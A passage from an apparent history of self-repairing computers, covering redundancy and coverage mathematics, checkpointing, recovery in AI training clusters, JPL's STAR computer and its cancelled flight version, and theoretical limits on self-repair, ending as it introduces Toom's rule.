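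A self-repairing machine can diagnose a fault less precisely than an engineer replacing individual tubes, because it only needs to find which replaceable unit is faulty. In Univac's design, special registers recorded the type of error and the memory address involved when an error was detected. A working processor could then read the other processors' registers and consult a catalogue of symptoms, much as Whirlwind's test program did. If this failed, the processor would swap units by trial and error until the system worked. With ten units and one fault, this takes at most ten trials. If two units may be faulty, there are 45 more combinations to try.

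### Replacing the unit

Ideally, a designer would divide the machine into very small replaceable units, so that a single fault wastes little good equipment. Breuer and Carlan gave this as a basic principle of redundancy, but noted that the detection and switching circuits limit how small the units can be. Joseph pointed out that the switching logic grows rapidly with the number of units. He therefore wanted large units, each performing a complete function, because there are many connections within a function and few between functions.

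The machine also has to disconnect the bad unit, which could otherwise keep sending wrong signals to the rest. Joseph suggested an electronic equivalent of fuses in every connection. "Blowing" them would cut off the unit, and the reverse operation would connect a spare. He proposed putting spares on the same wafer as the working circuits to reduce the number of external connections, but a crack like the one he worried about might then destroy both.

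Engineers disagreed about whether a spare should be switched off until it is needed. The Autonetics group cited preliminary data that unpowered equipment fails less often, and assumed a tenfold difference in failure rate for its simulations. Joseph thought that solid-state parts had no known wear-out mechanism and that idle spares were no more reliable than working ones, so the extra processors might as well do useful work.

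A unit's mean life depends heavily on whether its spares age before use. If they don't, a unit with one spare lasts 2/λ on average. If the spare fails at the full rate λ while it waits, the first failure of either unit comes after an average of 1/(2λ) and the survivor lasts another 1/λ, which adds up to 1.5/λ. With nine spares, the totals are 10/λ and 2.9/λ. Autonetics assumed that waiting spares fail at a tenth of the full rate, which gives 7.2/λ with nine spares.

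### Restoring the work

A spare doesn't contain the data the old unit held, and some results from before the replacement may be wrong. If there is a good copy, the machine can use it. Breuer and Carlan noted that the Saturn V computer switched to the good one of its two memories and then used it to rewrite the bad contents of the other. After a transient fault, both memories were sound again.

Where there is no second copy, the machine can use rollback, which means returning to a saved earlier state and repeating the work from there. In Univac's scheme, each critical section of a program began by storing a recovery address. After an error, the control program looked up this address and jumped to instructions the programmer had written. These might repeat the calculation, read the inputs again, substitute an acceptable value or abandon the task. The programmer had to choose because repetition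 isn't always safe. For example, a computer that has already fired a thruster shouldn't fire it again when the program rolls back.

Joseph reported that a short circuit in the memory of a Univac computer made it sensitive to other equipment in the room, so that a clicking telephone relay or an electric typewriter caused errors. The errors occurred every 30 milliseconds on average, yet the computer completed its real-time control task satisfactorily. This is good evidence that rollback can cope with very frequent transient errors, though the report comes from the manufacturer and provides little evidence about permanent faults.

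How often should a machine save its state? Let each save take a time δ, let τ be the interval between saves, and let M be the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction δ/τ of the machine's time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further fraction τ/(2M). The total, δ/τ + τ/(2M), is smallest when

τ = √(2δM).

If a machine fails every three hours and takes a minute to save its state, it should save about every 19 minutes, and it will lose about 10 per cent of its time. Cutting the save to five seconds reduces the loss to about 3 per cent. These figures assume that the time to save (τ) is much shorter than the time between failures (M), and they leave out restart time.

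The formula also assumes that the machine detects errors promptly. If the machine saves its state after an error occurs but before detecting it, the saved copy contains the error, and rollback restores it.

### What the early analyses promised

With perfect detection and switching, a unit with n spares that don't age has a mean life of (n + 1)/λ, where λ is the unit's failure rate, so nine spares give a tenfold gain. Designers could measure redundancy schemes against this ideal. Carter's bibliography includes Flehinger's 1958 paper on redundancy at various levels of a system and a 1962 paper by Griesmer, Miller and Roth on circuits designed to eliminate catastrophic failures. Dorrough credited Kletsky and others with some success in working out which single form of redundancy improves reliability most, but objected that their methods covered only duplicates of the same design and assumed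 that errors occur independently.

In Univac's forecast, Joseph said that the first computers ran for less than an hour between failures, that some in 1966 ran for thousands of hours, and that his methods would raise the figure to 100,000 hours or more. His estimate for one specific design was much higher, with a mean time between failures of more than 100,000 years. The design had two processors, two input/output units and three memory modules. With spares, it contained 2,000 integrated-circuit packages, each expected to fail 25 times per billion hours.

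Univac called this estimate pessimistic, but it covered only two ways for the system to fail: all the units of one kind could fail at the same time, or the spares of one kind could run out. It left out undetected faults and failed replacements. The Autonetics engineers at the same seminar were more cautious and assumed in their simulations that the computer would detect only 99 per cent of faults.

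### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that a machine detects and recovers from a fault once it has occurred. The usual reference for the idea is *Reliability modeling techniques for self-repairing computer systems* by Bouricius, Carter and Schneider (1969), and *Imperfect Fault Coverage* also dates the idea's wide recognition to that year. Bavuso traced it to a 1967 report by Roth and others, but the disagreement is minor because Roth's co-authors were the same three IBM engineers.

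Suppose a machine has one working unit with failure rate λ and n spares that don't age. Coverage matters because each time the working unit fails, the machine recovers with probability c and otherwise stops for good. Chalmers' *Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems 2011 Exercise 3* (2011) diagrams the case of one spare, with failures leading to the spare at rate cλ and to system failure at rate (1 − c)λ.

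The first unit lasts 1/λ on average. The machine reaches the first spare with probability c, and that spare adds another 1/λ. It reaches the second spare only if both replacements succeed, which has probability c². Adding up all the units gives a mean life of

(1/λ)(1 + c + c² + … + c^n) = (1/λ)(1 − c^(n+1))/(1 − c).

As n grows, c^(n+1) shrinks towards zero and the mean life rises towards 1/(λ(1 − c)), a limit it cannot exceed however many spares there are. The table gives the mean life as a multiple of 1/λ.

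| Coverage | 1 spare | 5 spares | 10 spares | 20 spares | Unlimited spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 10.5 | 19.0 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 20.8 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 | no limit |

With coverage of 0.9, even unlimited spares give only ten lifetimes, fewer than ten spares give with coverage of 0.99. A designer who already has several spares should therefore improve detection, diagnosis and switching next. Going by the table, the opposite seems true with a single spare, since raising coverage from 0.9 to 1 adds only a tenth of a lifetime.

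But mean life is a poor guide for a short mission, as it was for triplicated units. The number of failures in a time t follows the Poisson distribution, and the machine survives k of them with probability c^k as long as it has k spares. Its reliability is

R(t) = e^(−λt)[1 + cλt + (cλt)²/2! + … + (cλt)^n/n!].

If a mission lasts a hundredth of a unit's mean life, a machine with one spare and perfect coverage fails about 5 times in 100,000 missions. With coverage of 0.9, it fails about 104 times, and unlimited spares reduce this only to about 100. Nearly all these failures happen because the machine mishandles the first fault, so coverage matters most here, even with a single spare.

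The same reasoning changes Univac's forecast. At the assumed rate, one of the 2,000 packages fails about every 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. If one in a hundred of these failures stops the system because it goes undetected or cannot be switched out, the mean life falls from 100,000 years to about 230. To keep the original figure, the machine would need coverage of about 99.998 per cent.

A number like that is hard to demonstrate. Engineers can insert faults and count how many the machine handles. If it handles all of them, they need about 3/(1 − c) trials to claim with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least c. That is 300 trials for coverage of 0.99 and about 130,000 for Univac's figure. The inserted faults must also resemble natural ones. Running the machine and waiting for a failure is no better. Bavuso expected aircraft control computers to need a failure probability of at most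 10^−9 in ten hours, and thought life testing an impractical way to verify it. At that rate, engineers would have to run a test for more than a million years to expect one failure.

Bavuso divided coverage into detection, isolation and recovery, and wanted it to vary with time, because latent faults and the phase of a flight both affect the chance of success. A machine might also handle memory faults very well and processor faults badly. The constant c in the formula averages over these differences, but the warning about spares still holds.

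Regular repair doesn't remove the problem. Arnold (1973), at Bell Telephone Laboratories, considered a duplicated system that technicians can repair, as in telephone exchanges that diagnosed their own faults. He showed that even a few faults that can each bring down the whole system can severely shorten the time to failure. For example, suppose each of two working units fails every 1,000 hours on average and takes an hour to repair. The system's mean time to failure is about 57 years if it goes down only when both units are out, but about 5 years if one fault in a hundred brings it down by itself.

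Adding units can even make a machine less reliable. Bavuso's group at NASA modelled the Fault Tolerant Multiprocessor, an aircraft computer with ten processors and five communication buses, and found that it was more likely to fail within ten hours with ten memory modules than with eight. Extra modules bring extra faults, and the model treated any second fault during a recovery as fatal. The assumption was deliberately harsh, since the real design could survive many double faults. Bavuso expected a more realistic model to show a benefit from redundancy again, but it would have been much larger. The simplified model already had 865 states, reduced from about 10 million.

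### Recovery in AI training clusters

Companies now use the same cycle to keep large AI training runs going. Training a large language model can require thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic. The GPUs work in step, so a single failure usually stops the whole run, as one failed vacuum tube could stop ENIAC.

Meta's 2024 report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one about every three hours. That is one for roughly every 50,000 hours of GPU operation, so if interruptions grow in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automatic recovery handled more than 99 per cent of them, and only three required significant manual work. Another 47 interruptions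 were planned, either for maintenance such as firmware upgrades or so that operators could change the configuration or the data.

In 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described its recovery system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. When quick tests don't identify the faulty machine, the system compares what the machines were doing and removes a whole group that probably contains the fault. This also removes some working machines, but it avoids a long search. Spare machines that have already passed their checks take over, and training resumes from a saved state. ByteDance reported that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent 97 per cent of its time on productive training.

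Both companies' figures depend on the system detecting faults. In silent data corruption, hardware produces a wrong result without any error signal, so the cycle never starts. Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions to silent data corruption, but its log can't include corruption that nobody noticed.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a 2025 paper by Ma, Pei and colleagues, compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service for this fault. Most of the errors were small at each step, but models trained on the faulty machines could still end up with different weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and on some machines the corruption caused sudden jumps in the training error. The saved states from such a run contain the corrupted weights, so rolling back to them doesn't undo the damage.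 Engineers need either a state saved before the corruption began or an independent check, such as repeating part of the calculation on another machine.

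## The JPL STAR computer, 1961 to 1972

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) computer combined error detection, retries, rollback and spare units in one working machine. Algirdas Avižienis, a Lithuanian-born engineer who had written his doctoral thesis on computer arithmetic, designed it. Rennels and Ercegovac, in *From the University of Illinois via JPL and UCLA to Vytautas Magnus*, date his idea to about 1961. JPL had become a NASA laboratory and needed computers that could last up to ten years in space without repair. Early solar arrays could supply only a few tens of watts to these computers, and chips suited to the radiation in space held only a few logic gates each.

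The team had an arithmetic processor working by about 1966. Avižienis (1969), in *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers*, reported that a minimal version of the whole machine ran its first short program on 24 March 1969. *The STAR (Self-Testing And Repairing) Computer* (Avižienis, Gilley and colleagues, 1971) gives the fullest description. The team wanted to find out what problems arise in turning the theory of self-repair into hardware, and they gave the machine the capacity to guide an uncrewed spacecraft to the outer planets. Such a spacecraft would have to look after itself because, as the news magazine *Time* explained, a radio signal from Neptune takes four hours to reach the Earth, so instructions for dealing with a fault would arrive at least eight hours after it occurred.

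### Why Avižienis preferred spares to voting

Engineers had already used masking in space. Avižienis discussed the Saturn V computer and the processor of NASA's Orbiting Astronomical Observatory, whose designers replaced each component with two or four copies wired together. The processor had about 70,000 parts and a predicted chance of about 0.75 of lasting through storage, launch and a year in orbit. Because the copies hid each other's failures, engineers couldn't find a dead component by testing the finished machine. The method also relied on the copies failing independently, which was doubtful once manufacturers packed many components onto one chip.

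Triplicating whole modules avoided these problems but didn't suit long missions, because a trio loses its advantage over a single unit as time passes. The Saturn V computer's reliability target covered 250 hours, and a ten-year mission is about 350 times as long. Avižienis and colleagues cited early analyses in which standby spares multiplied a computer's mean life by ten or more, while triplication typically multiplied it by less than two. They acknowledged that the larger gain, which came from idealised models, depended heavily on coverage.

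Another reason to use standby spares was power. A triplicated computer runs three copies of everything continuously, whereas one with standby spares can run a single copy of most units and leave the rest switched off. Unpowered parts might also fail less often. A designer can add spares of the least reliable unit without increasing the computer's power needs, and the computer can keep running until it has used every one. A trio that has lost two units can't use the remaining good one. Spares are also easier to isolate. The three channels of a voting computer meet at each voter, and Avižienis warned that a fault that spread through a voter to two channels would defeat the vote.

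These advantages required a monitor that could detect faults and manage the replacement while rarely failing itself. He thought aerospace computers had not used spares in this way mainly because they lacked such monitors. STAR was not the only computer with unpowered spares, however. The NASA Office of Logic Design also lists the onboard processor of the astronomical satellite OAO-B.

### Replaceable units on two buses

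STAR had separate units for arithmetic, for logic, for input, output and interrupts, and for keeping track of the program. It also had a read-only memory of 16,384 words and could use up to twelve read-write memories of 4,096 words each. Each unit decoded its own instructions, so it needed only 14 signal lines to the rest of the machine. This made a faulty unit fairly easy to identify and simple to replace.

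The units exchanged words over two buses, which are sets of shared wires. One bus carried words out of the memories and the other carried words into them. A word had 32 bits, or binary digits, but each bus had only four data wires, so the word travelled as eight groups of four bits. This was slower than sending all 32 bits at once, but it needed less hardware and suited the error-detecting code.

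### The check digit

Each number had 28 bits, and the remaining four held a check digit. If r is the remainder when the number is divided by 15, the check digit is

c = 15 − r.

The number and its check digit therefore always add up to a multiple of 15.

Dividing 1,000 by 15 leaves a remainder of 10, so the check digit is 15 − 10, or 5. The checking circuit can test the word without dividing, by adding up its four-bit groups. This works because moving a group one place to the left multiplies its value by 16, and 16 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 15, so the group's remainder stays the same. In binary, 1,000 is 0011 1110 1000, and the groups are 3, 14 and 8. Together with the check digit they add up to 30, which is a multiple of 15, so the word passes.

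Suppose a fault changes the sixth bit from the left in that row from 1 to 0. That bit is worth 64, so the number becomes 936 and its groups become 3, 10 and 8. With the check digit, which is still 5, they add up to 26. Dividing 26 by 15 leaves a remainder of 11, so the checker reports an error.

The code catches any single flipped bit, because the flip changes the number by a power of two, and no power of two is divisible by 15. Two flipped bits can go undetected if together they change the number by a multiple of 15. For example, clearing the bit worth 16 and setting the bit worth 1 lowers the number by 15. When a fault scrambles a word completely, about one result in 15 is still valid, compared with one in two for a parity check.

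Avižienis (1970), in *Self-Testing and Repairing Computer*, the patent for the machine, stated that using the remainder r itself as the check digit, instead of 15 − r, would detect fewer errors when a word travels group by group. A broken bus wire affects the same position in every group. Suppose a wire stuck at 1 adds 1 to one group of the number and 1 to the check digit. A plain remainder would still match the number, because both have risen by 1. With 15 − r, the total is too large by 2 and the check fails. A stuck wire can alter at most eight groups, all in the same direction, so it can never change the total by a multiple of 15.

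The number zero had the check digit 15, or 1111 in binary, so a word of all zeros was never valid. The machine needed this to distinguish a unit without power, which put only zeros on the bus, from one that was sending the number zero.

The check digits of two numbers also determine the check digit of their sum, as remainders do. The check digits of 1,000 and 7 are 5 and 8, which add up to 13, the correct check digit for 1,007. STAR could therefore check its arithmetic without a second arithmetic processor. The relation doesn't hold for logical operations, which work on each bit separately, so the machine ran two logic processors and compared their outputs.

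The address part of each STAR instruction had its own check digit. The operation code, which tells the units what to do, consisted of three four-bit groups, each containing exactly two 1s. A single flipped bit would leave a group with one 1 or three, so the machine could detect the error. Each group had six valid patterns, giving 216 possible codes, enough for STAR's 180 instructions. Each read-write memory location also stored the check digit of its own address, so the machine could often detect that it had read from the wrong place.

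### One fault from detection to replacement

Some faults leave words intact, but a unit may fail to act, or act at the wrong moment and transmit at the same time as another unit on the bus. STAR therefore had a test and repair processor (TARP), which monitored the words on both buses and the behaviour of the units. From each instruction, it predicted which units should be sending, which should have finished and what kind of code should appear on each bus. The units reported their status over separate wires, and the TARP compared these reports with its predictions.

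Suppose a part fails in the arithmetic processor, leaving one of the processor's output bits stuck at 0. During an addition the processor sends a wrong result, and the checker on the bus finds a total that is not a multiple of 15. The TARP had predicted that the arithmetic processor would send this word, and the status reports confirm that no other unit was sending. The TARP therefore attributes the fault to the arithmetic processor and stops the machine.

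It has the program repeat a section before it replaces the processor, because the fault may be transient. It sends a reset signal, which returns every powered unit to its starting state, and then broadcasts an instruction to jump to the rollback address, where the repeat begins. Before each change of the rollback address, the program has to store the contents of all the registers it will need in two memory units, so that the repeated section can start from correct values even if one of those memories has failed.

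If the addition now gives a valid result, the program continues and the arithmetic processor stays in service. In this example the bit is still stuck, so the checker finds another error. The TARP switches off the faulty processor, switches on a spare, sends another reset and jumps back to the same address. In the experimental machine, engineers could choose how many times the TARP repeated the work before it replaced the processor.

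Replacing a memory took longer because the spare was empty. Software had to load it, using the other copy for anything the machine held in duplicate. The new unit then took over the old one's name, so programs could keep using the same addresses. The operating system also prevented a rollback from repeating events that must happen only once.

STAR replaced a failed unit by turning off its power and turning on a spare. The data lines of all the units, including the spares, were permanently connected to the buses through isolating circuits. A unit without power sent only zeros, so it didn't disturb the others. STAR therefore needed one power switch per unit and no switches on the data lines. The Stanford Research Institute developed a magnetic switch that would open after most failures inside it, disconnecting the unit. Even so, according to the patent, the reliability of the switching limited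 that of the entire system. Tomayko (1986), in *Lessons Learned in Creating Spacecraft Computer Systems*, also considered the switches STAR's weak point, because the spares would be useless if they failed to switch.

### Three TARPs and two spares

A faulty test-and-repair processor (TARP) could have replaced healthy units or ignored broken ones. STAR therefore ran three TARPs at once, with two more as spares, and acted on a command only if at least two of them issued it. The vote took place in the control windings of the power switches, so there was no separate voting circuit to protect.

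If one TARP disagreed with the other two, they first reset its internal state to match theirs. This was enough if a temporary disturbance had caused the error. If it still disagreed, it went back to standby, and a spare was switched on, copied the state of the two good TARPs and joined them. The computer then rolled back and resumed its program. Avižienis told Time that the majority "kicks out the minority" and "brainwashes" a spare with its own knowledge.

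This procedure changed during the project. In 1969 an outvoted TARP went straight to standby, although the machine could try it again later in case its fault had been transient. The 1971 version resynchronised the outvoted TARP first, so a brief disturbance did not use up a spare. In principle, five TARPs could survive three permanent failures if these came one at a time, since two good ones could still outvote a faulty third.

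Having three TARPs always switched on was costly, so the designers kept them as simple as they could.

### A game of blackjack

A power cut would stop the whole machine, including all three TARPs. For this case, and for faults that the TARP could not locate, the designers wired in a procedure called "disaster restart", which began with all units except the TARPs switched off and then brought the machine back into operation. The TARPs kept the rollback address and the record of memory assignments in storage that held its contents without power, and programs were supposed to keep their rollback data in such storage too.

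Time described a demonstration in which JPL's scientists briefly cut STAR's power while it was playing blackjack. When the power returned, the computer acknowledged the interruption, resumed the game where it had left off and won. The win was presumably luck, but to resume the game STAR had to restart itself and recover the state of play. The demonstration tested only one kind of transient fault and didn't require STAR to find or replace a broken unit.

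STAR's engineers had worked out the remedies beforehand, and the machine chose by fixed rules whether to repeat the work, replace the unit or restart everything. Time gave it too much credit by comparing it with HAL, the computer in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001*, on the grounds that STAR could diagnose its own flaws and "figure out ways to overcome them". In Dorrough's terms, it had redundancy and monitoring but very little capacity to learn. Its identical spares could not have corrected a design fault, and Time itself pointed out that a burst of failures could disable units faster than the machine could replace them.

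The team built STAR partly to study how it responded to deliberate faults. Avižienis planned in 1969 to inject transient faults and observe the recovery, and Rennels and Ercegovac count Rennels's work on the machine among the earliest fault-injection experiments. Time reported that STAR did well in most test situations, which is encouraging but vague. The 1971 paper gives no measured figure for coverage.

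People still repaired the machine when the damage was severe. Shortly before the first international symposium on fault-tolerant computing, where JPL planned to display STAR, a laboratory power supply jumped from 5 to 50 volts. Rennels spent the weekend soldering new chips onto the circuit boards of one module.

### The predicted reliability

Avižienis and colleagues estimated STAR's reliability by comparing it with the computer used on Mariner 6 and 7, which flew past Mars in 1969. They chose this computer because detailed failure data were available. The Mariner computer was much simpler, with only 16 kinds of instruction, and the comparison did not account for STAR's greater computing power.

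The team estimated that one unit of a computer as powerful as STAR would contain a third as many components as the entire Mariner computer. With eight units and no redundancy, such a computer would be 8/3 as complex as Mariner's and, if built from the same components, would fail 8/3 times as often. STAR's units also needed error-detecting circuits. The team allowed an extra seventh for these, since each word had 32 bits instead of the 28 it would otherwise have needed. Each STAR unit was therefore 8/21 as complex as the Mariner computer.

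In the model, STAR works as long as at least one unit of each of the eight kinds survives and enough TARPs remain to form a majority. The team considered two and three spares of each kind. Because nobody knew how fast unpowered parts deteriorate, they used two limiting cases, one in which spares fail as often as working units and one in which spares never fail.

The table shows the results of applying the standard formulas for standby spares to these assumptions. Each row is a point in the mission, identified by the probability that the Mariner computer would still be working. The lower STAR figure is for spares that fail at the full rate even while switched off, and the higher one is for spares that never fail while switched off.

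| Mariner computer | Computer as powerful as STAR, no redundancy | STAR with two spares of each unit | STAR with three spares of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 99.95–99.99% | above 99.99% |
| 37% | 7% | 74–93% | 91–99% |
| 14% | 0.5% | 21–60% | 44–88% |

STAR does better than the Mariner computer in every row, although it has far more parts. A third spare helps little early in the mission and a great deal later. The uncertainty about ageing also grows with time. In the last row, two spares that don't age are more useful than three that do.

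These predictions come from a model that covers only permanent faults. It includes the chance that the TARPs break down and the additional circuits for error detection, but it assumes that working TARPs handle every fault correctly. By the time given in the table's first row, the eight working units have had about 0.3 failures on average. If the machine mishandled one failure in a hundred, the risk that it had stopped by then would rise from at most 0.05 per cent to almost 0.4 per cent. The designers were cautious in other respects, for instance requiring a surviving memory in each of two groups of three, although the real machine could run with only one of the six. They declined to predict an absolute lifetime because failure rates for the flight components were not yet well established.

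### The planned flight version

JPL intended a version of STAR for the Thermoelectric Outer Planet Spacecraft, or TOPS. The laboratory machine occupied more than 100 cubic feet, according to Time, and Avižienis hoped to reduce it to two cubic feet and 50 watts. The official limits for the flight computer were 40 watts and 40 pounds (18 kilograms). The computer also needed at least a 0.95 probability of completing a 100,000-hour (11.4-year) mission, and it had to prevent any single internal fault from ending the mission. A computer with no spares and a constant failure rate would need a mean life of about 220 years to reach that probability.

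The designers cut the instruction set by more than half and removed the main arithmetic processor, because making the same circuits smaller would not have been enough to meet these limits. The logic processor took over addition and subtraction, and programs carried out multiplication and division. The designers kept all the self-repair and used some of the saved hardware and time for extra checks, such as duplicate control circuits and an option to read each word back after storing it.

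The computer was also meant to maintain the rest of the spacecraft. For example, it would monitor pressures and temperatures in the propulsion system, and if fuel flowed abnormally, it would shut down the motor and switch to another valve. It would replace a leaking valve in the attitude-control system in much the same way. George Gilley, one of Avižienis's doctoral students, studied the procedures in detail for a simplified model of TOPS. Avižienis and colleagues concluded that fully automatic maintenance of a complex spacecraft was feasible and that engineers could describe it precisely enough to write the programs, but no one had yet tested this conclusion on a spacecraft.

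### Why it never flew

TOPS was the spacecraft for the Grand Tour, a plan to visit all five outer planets, including Pluto, which was then classed as a planet, during an alignment that occurs about once in 175 years. Butrica writes in *Voyager* that NASA expected four launches to cost $750 million to $900 million, plus $106 million for the rockets. Developing TOPS and STAR made up a substantial part of the cost. In March 1971 the White House budget office asked NASA to study simpler and cheaper spacecraft. That August, a panel of scientists voted 12 to 1 for the Grand Tour, but recommended a smaller Mariner mission to Jupiter and Saturn if money was too short.

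In December 1971 NASA's administrator, James Fletcher, learned that President Nixon would not pay for both the Space Shuttle and the full Grand Tour. Fletcher gave up the TOPS version within days, and Nixon announced the decision on 5 January 1972. The replacement, Mariner Jupiter-Saturn, was priced at $360 million, compared with about $1 billion for the Grand Tour. Butrica attributes the cancellation less to the price than to competition for a shrinking budget with the Shuttle, a space telescope and the Viking Mars mission. Scientists had also disagreed in public about whether the Grand Tour was worth the money. STAR added to the cost, but nothing in this history suggests that NASA cancelled the mission because the computer didn't work.

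NASA assigned the TOPS team to the cheaper mission, which it later renamed Voyager. The two Voyagers used the same planetary alignment, and the engineers quietly intended them to go on to Uranus and Neptune, but neither spacecraft used STAR's architecture. Tomayko describes three pairs of computers on each spacecraft, one pair each for commands, attitude control and flight data. The command computer came from the Viking orbiter with nearly the same software, and the attitude-control computer was a faster version of it. Tomayko thinks this arrangement mostly reflected JPL's organisation, in which different sections supplied different parts of a spacecraft.

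Voyager 2 had no TARP, but it flew for about twelve years between its launch in 1977 and its pass by Neptune in 1989, longer than the 100,000 hours planned for TOPS. The two Voyagers are a small sample, however, and engineers on Earth could reprogram an onboard computer by radio, an ability that Butrica calls vital to keeping Voyager 2 in operation. STAR's designers had wanted a spacecraft that could operate without such help.

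Later research continued parts of the idea. JPL's Unified Data System of the 1970s had several processors that could work in different combinations, so one failure would change the arrangement without reducing performance. The designers of the Jupiter spacecraft Galileo borrowed the system's terminology but kept two largely separate sets of equipment. In *Fault-Tolerant Computer Study* (1981), Rennels, Avižienis and Ercegovac proposed small computer modules built around commercial microprocessors. Two processors in each module would do the same work, and a circuit would compare their outputs and disable the module if they differed, so a backup could take over. STAR had used its check digits to avoid duplicating the arithmetic processor, but ten years later engineers could simply buy a second one.

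## Who repairs the repairer

A repair mechanism can also fail. A comparison circuit or a power switch is made of the same kinds of parts as the units it helps repair. Adding a second mechanism to repair the first creates the need for a third. E. M. Forster described this problem in a 1909 story in which the Mending Apparatus breaks down. Every such chain ends in a hard core of parts that must work for any repair to happen but that nothing repairs.

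A designer can make the hard core small and dependable, use several repairers that can fix one another, or build the ability to repair into every part of the machine.

### Making the hard core small

Suppose that a machine breaks down at a constant rate λ and that a repair unit mends it at once every time. The repair unit fails at rate μ, and nothing mends it. After it fails, the machine carries on until its own next breakdown, so the average life of the whole is

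1/μ + 1/λ.

If the machine breaks down every 1,000 hours and the repair unit, being simpler, fails every 20,000, the machine lasts 21,000 hours on average. A second unit that repairs the first, and is again twenty times as reliable, would add 400,000 hours.

Adding repairers is therefore worthwhile as long as each is much simpler than the thing it repairs. The chain of repairers can't be long, because even the simplest one has to recognise a fault and operate a switch. The calculation also assumes that a broken repair unit merely stops working. A broken unit that switches off healthy ones may be worse than no repair unit at all, which is partly why STAR's designers triplicated their monitor.

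The hard core of a theoretical design is easy to overlook. Von Neumann's multiplexed machine, for example, depended on a huge number of perfect connections. Gács objected that nobody could lay out those connections in three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that a wire becomes almost certain to fail as it gets longer.

### Repairers that repair one another

Suppose instead that each of n machines can restore any of the others. Each hour, every machine breaks down with probability p, independently of the rest, and the survivors restore it before the next hour. The group is lost only if all n break down in the same hour, which has probability p^n, so it lasts p^(−n) hours on average. With p at 1 per cent, one machine lasts 100 hours, two last 10,000 hours and five last 10 billion hours, or more than a million years.

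Shared causes of failure undermine this result, as they do for voting. If a fire or a power surge disables every member once in a million hours on average, the group's average lifetime can't exceed about 114 years, however many members it has. The calculation also assumes that a faulty member never damages a healthy one while trying to repair it.

Manning's 1975 MIT doctoral thesis, *Automatic Test, Configuration, and Repair of Cellular Arrays*, presents a design for chips on which this kind of mutual repair might work. Each chip is a grid of identical cells, and the information stored in a cell determines what it does. A computer connected to one cell extends a "loading arm" across the grid by programming a path of cells to carry its instructions further. The computer monitors the arm's growth, routes it around faulty cells, and sends test signals through cells it has already programmed.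 It then assembles the desired machine from the good cells.

In such a repair, the computer gives the work to different cells without moving anything. The machine on the grid can itself be a computer that tests, configures and repairs the cells around it, so two of them could in principle maintain each other. Manning let each signal line connect only a few cells, which limits the damage from a broken line. The arm still can't reach a good cell if faulty ones block the way, and the supply of good cells only shrinks.

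### Löfgren's limits on self-repair

The Swedish systems theorist Lars Löfgren studied automata in which errors can occur in any part, including the parts that do the repairing. He presented the work at a bionics symposium in New York in 1961 and published it the following year. He used two kinds of model that von Neumann had considered. In a kinematic model, the machine assembles parts that move around, as in von Neumann's 1948 lecture. In a tessellation model, the machine is a pattern of states in a grid of fixed cells.

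Löfgren compared the lifespans of automata within a class and showed that an automaton that no other member outlives must contain a repairing mechanism. He proposed calling such an automaton self-repairing with respect to the class, so whether a machine counts as self-repairing depends on the machines it is compared with.

He also found that a self-repairing system has a finite lifespan if it is well-localised with respect to its inputs and outputs, which roughly means that it has a definite place, with particular parts that receive the inputs and deliver the outputs. One would expect this because, if every part can fail, there is some chance q, perhaps tiny, that all the essential parts fail in any given hour. The chance of surviving t hours is then at most (1 − q)^t, which approaches zero as t grows. The five machines in the example above would last a very long time but would eventually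 fail.

Automata that aren't tied to a place can have infinite lifespans, and Löfgren found that they also have the properties of self-reproducing machines. In the simplest model of a growing colony of such machines, each member breaks down at rate d and builds a copy of itself at a higher rate b. A colony that starts with one member dies out with probability d/b and otherwise grows without limit. If members build copies twice as fast as they break down, a colony of ten has about one chance in 1,000 of ever dying out.

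Löfgren likened localised machines to individual animals, which all die, and non-localised ones to biological societies, which can outlive every member. His result suggests that a computer confined to a limited space is unlikely to run forever. A colony of machines could last longer, but it would need unlimited space and material, and its members would have to be able to build one another.

### Why the machine needs a description of itself

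A machine that makes its own replacement parts needs a record of what each part should be like. If it copied the part it was replacing, it would copy the damage too. An undamaged duplicate elsewhere in the machine might serve as a pattern, but inspecting a working part can disturb it, and its state may change during the inspection.

*From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann's automaton uses the tape holding its description in two ways. The constructing unit follows the tape as instructions, and the copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore only has to describe the automaton. This avoids another apparent regress, in which the tape would also have to describe its own contents for the machine to build a complete copy of itself.

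Von Neumann later designed such a machine for a grid in which each cell has 29 possible states. He left the manuscript unfinished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks corrected and completed it, and published it in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

If the tape is damaged, the machine that holds it may continue to work normally because its existing parts are still sound, but the fault will appear in whatever it builds next. The copying unit also duplicates the altered tape, so the mistake becomes part of the design and every later copy inherits it. Von Neumann wanted his machines to be capable of such inherited changes because some could lead to more complex descendants, but a machine meant to stay the same has to prevent them.

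Suppose a description has a million digits and each copying changes any given digit with a probability of one in 10 million. A single copy has about a 90 per cent chance of being entirely correct, but after ten generations the chance is 37 per cent. If the machine keeps three tapes and takes a majority vote on each digit, an error survives only when at least two tapes are wrong at the same place. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the description then falls to about 3 in 100 million per generation. This assumes that the vote itself never fails, so protecting the description requires another repairer.

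Von Neumann's design had no system for maintaining itself. *From Idea to Reality* describes it as very susceptible to external damage. He had worked on reliability and self-reproduction as the two main problems of complicated machines, but he died before he could combine them.

### Toom's rule

The Russian mathematician Andrei Toom found a simple rule by which every part of a medium helps to repair it. The rule applies to a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that all update together according to the states of their neighbours. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour.

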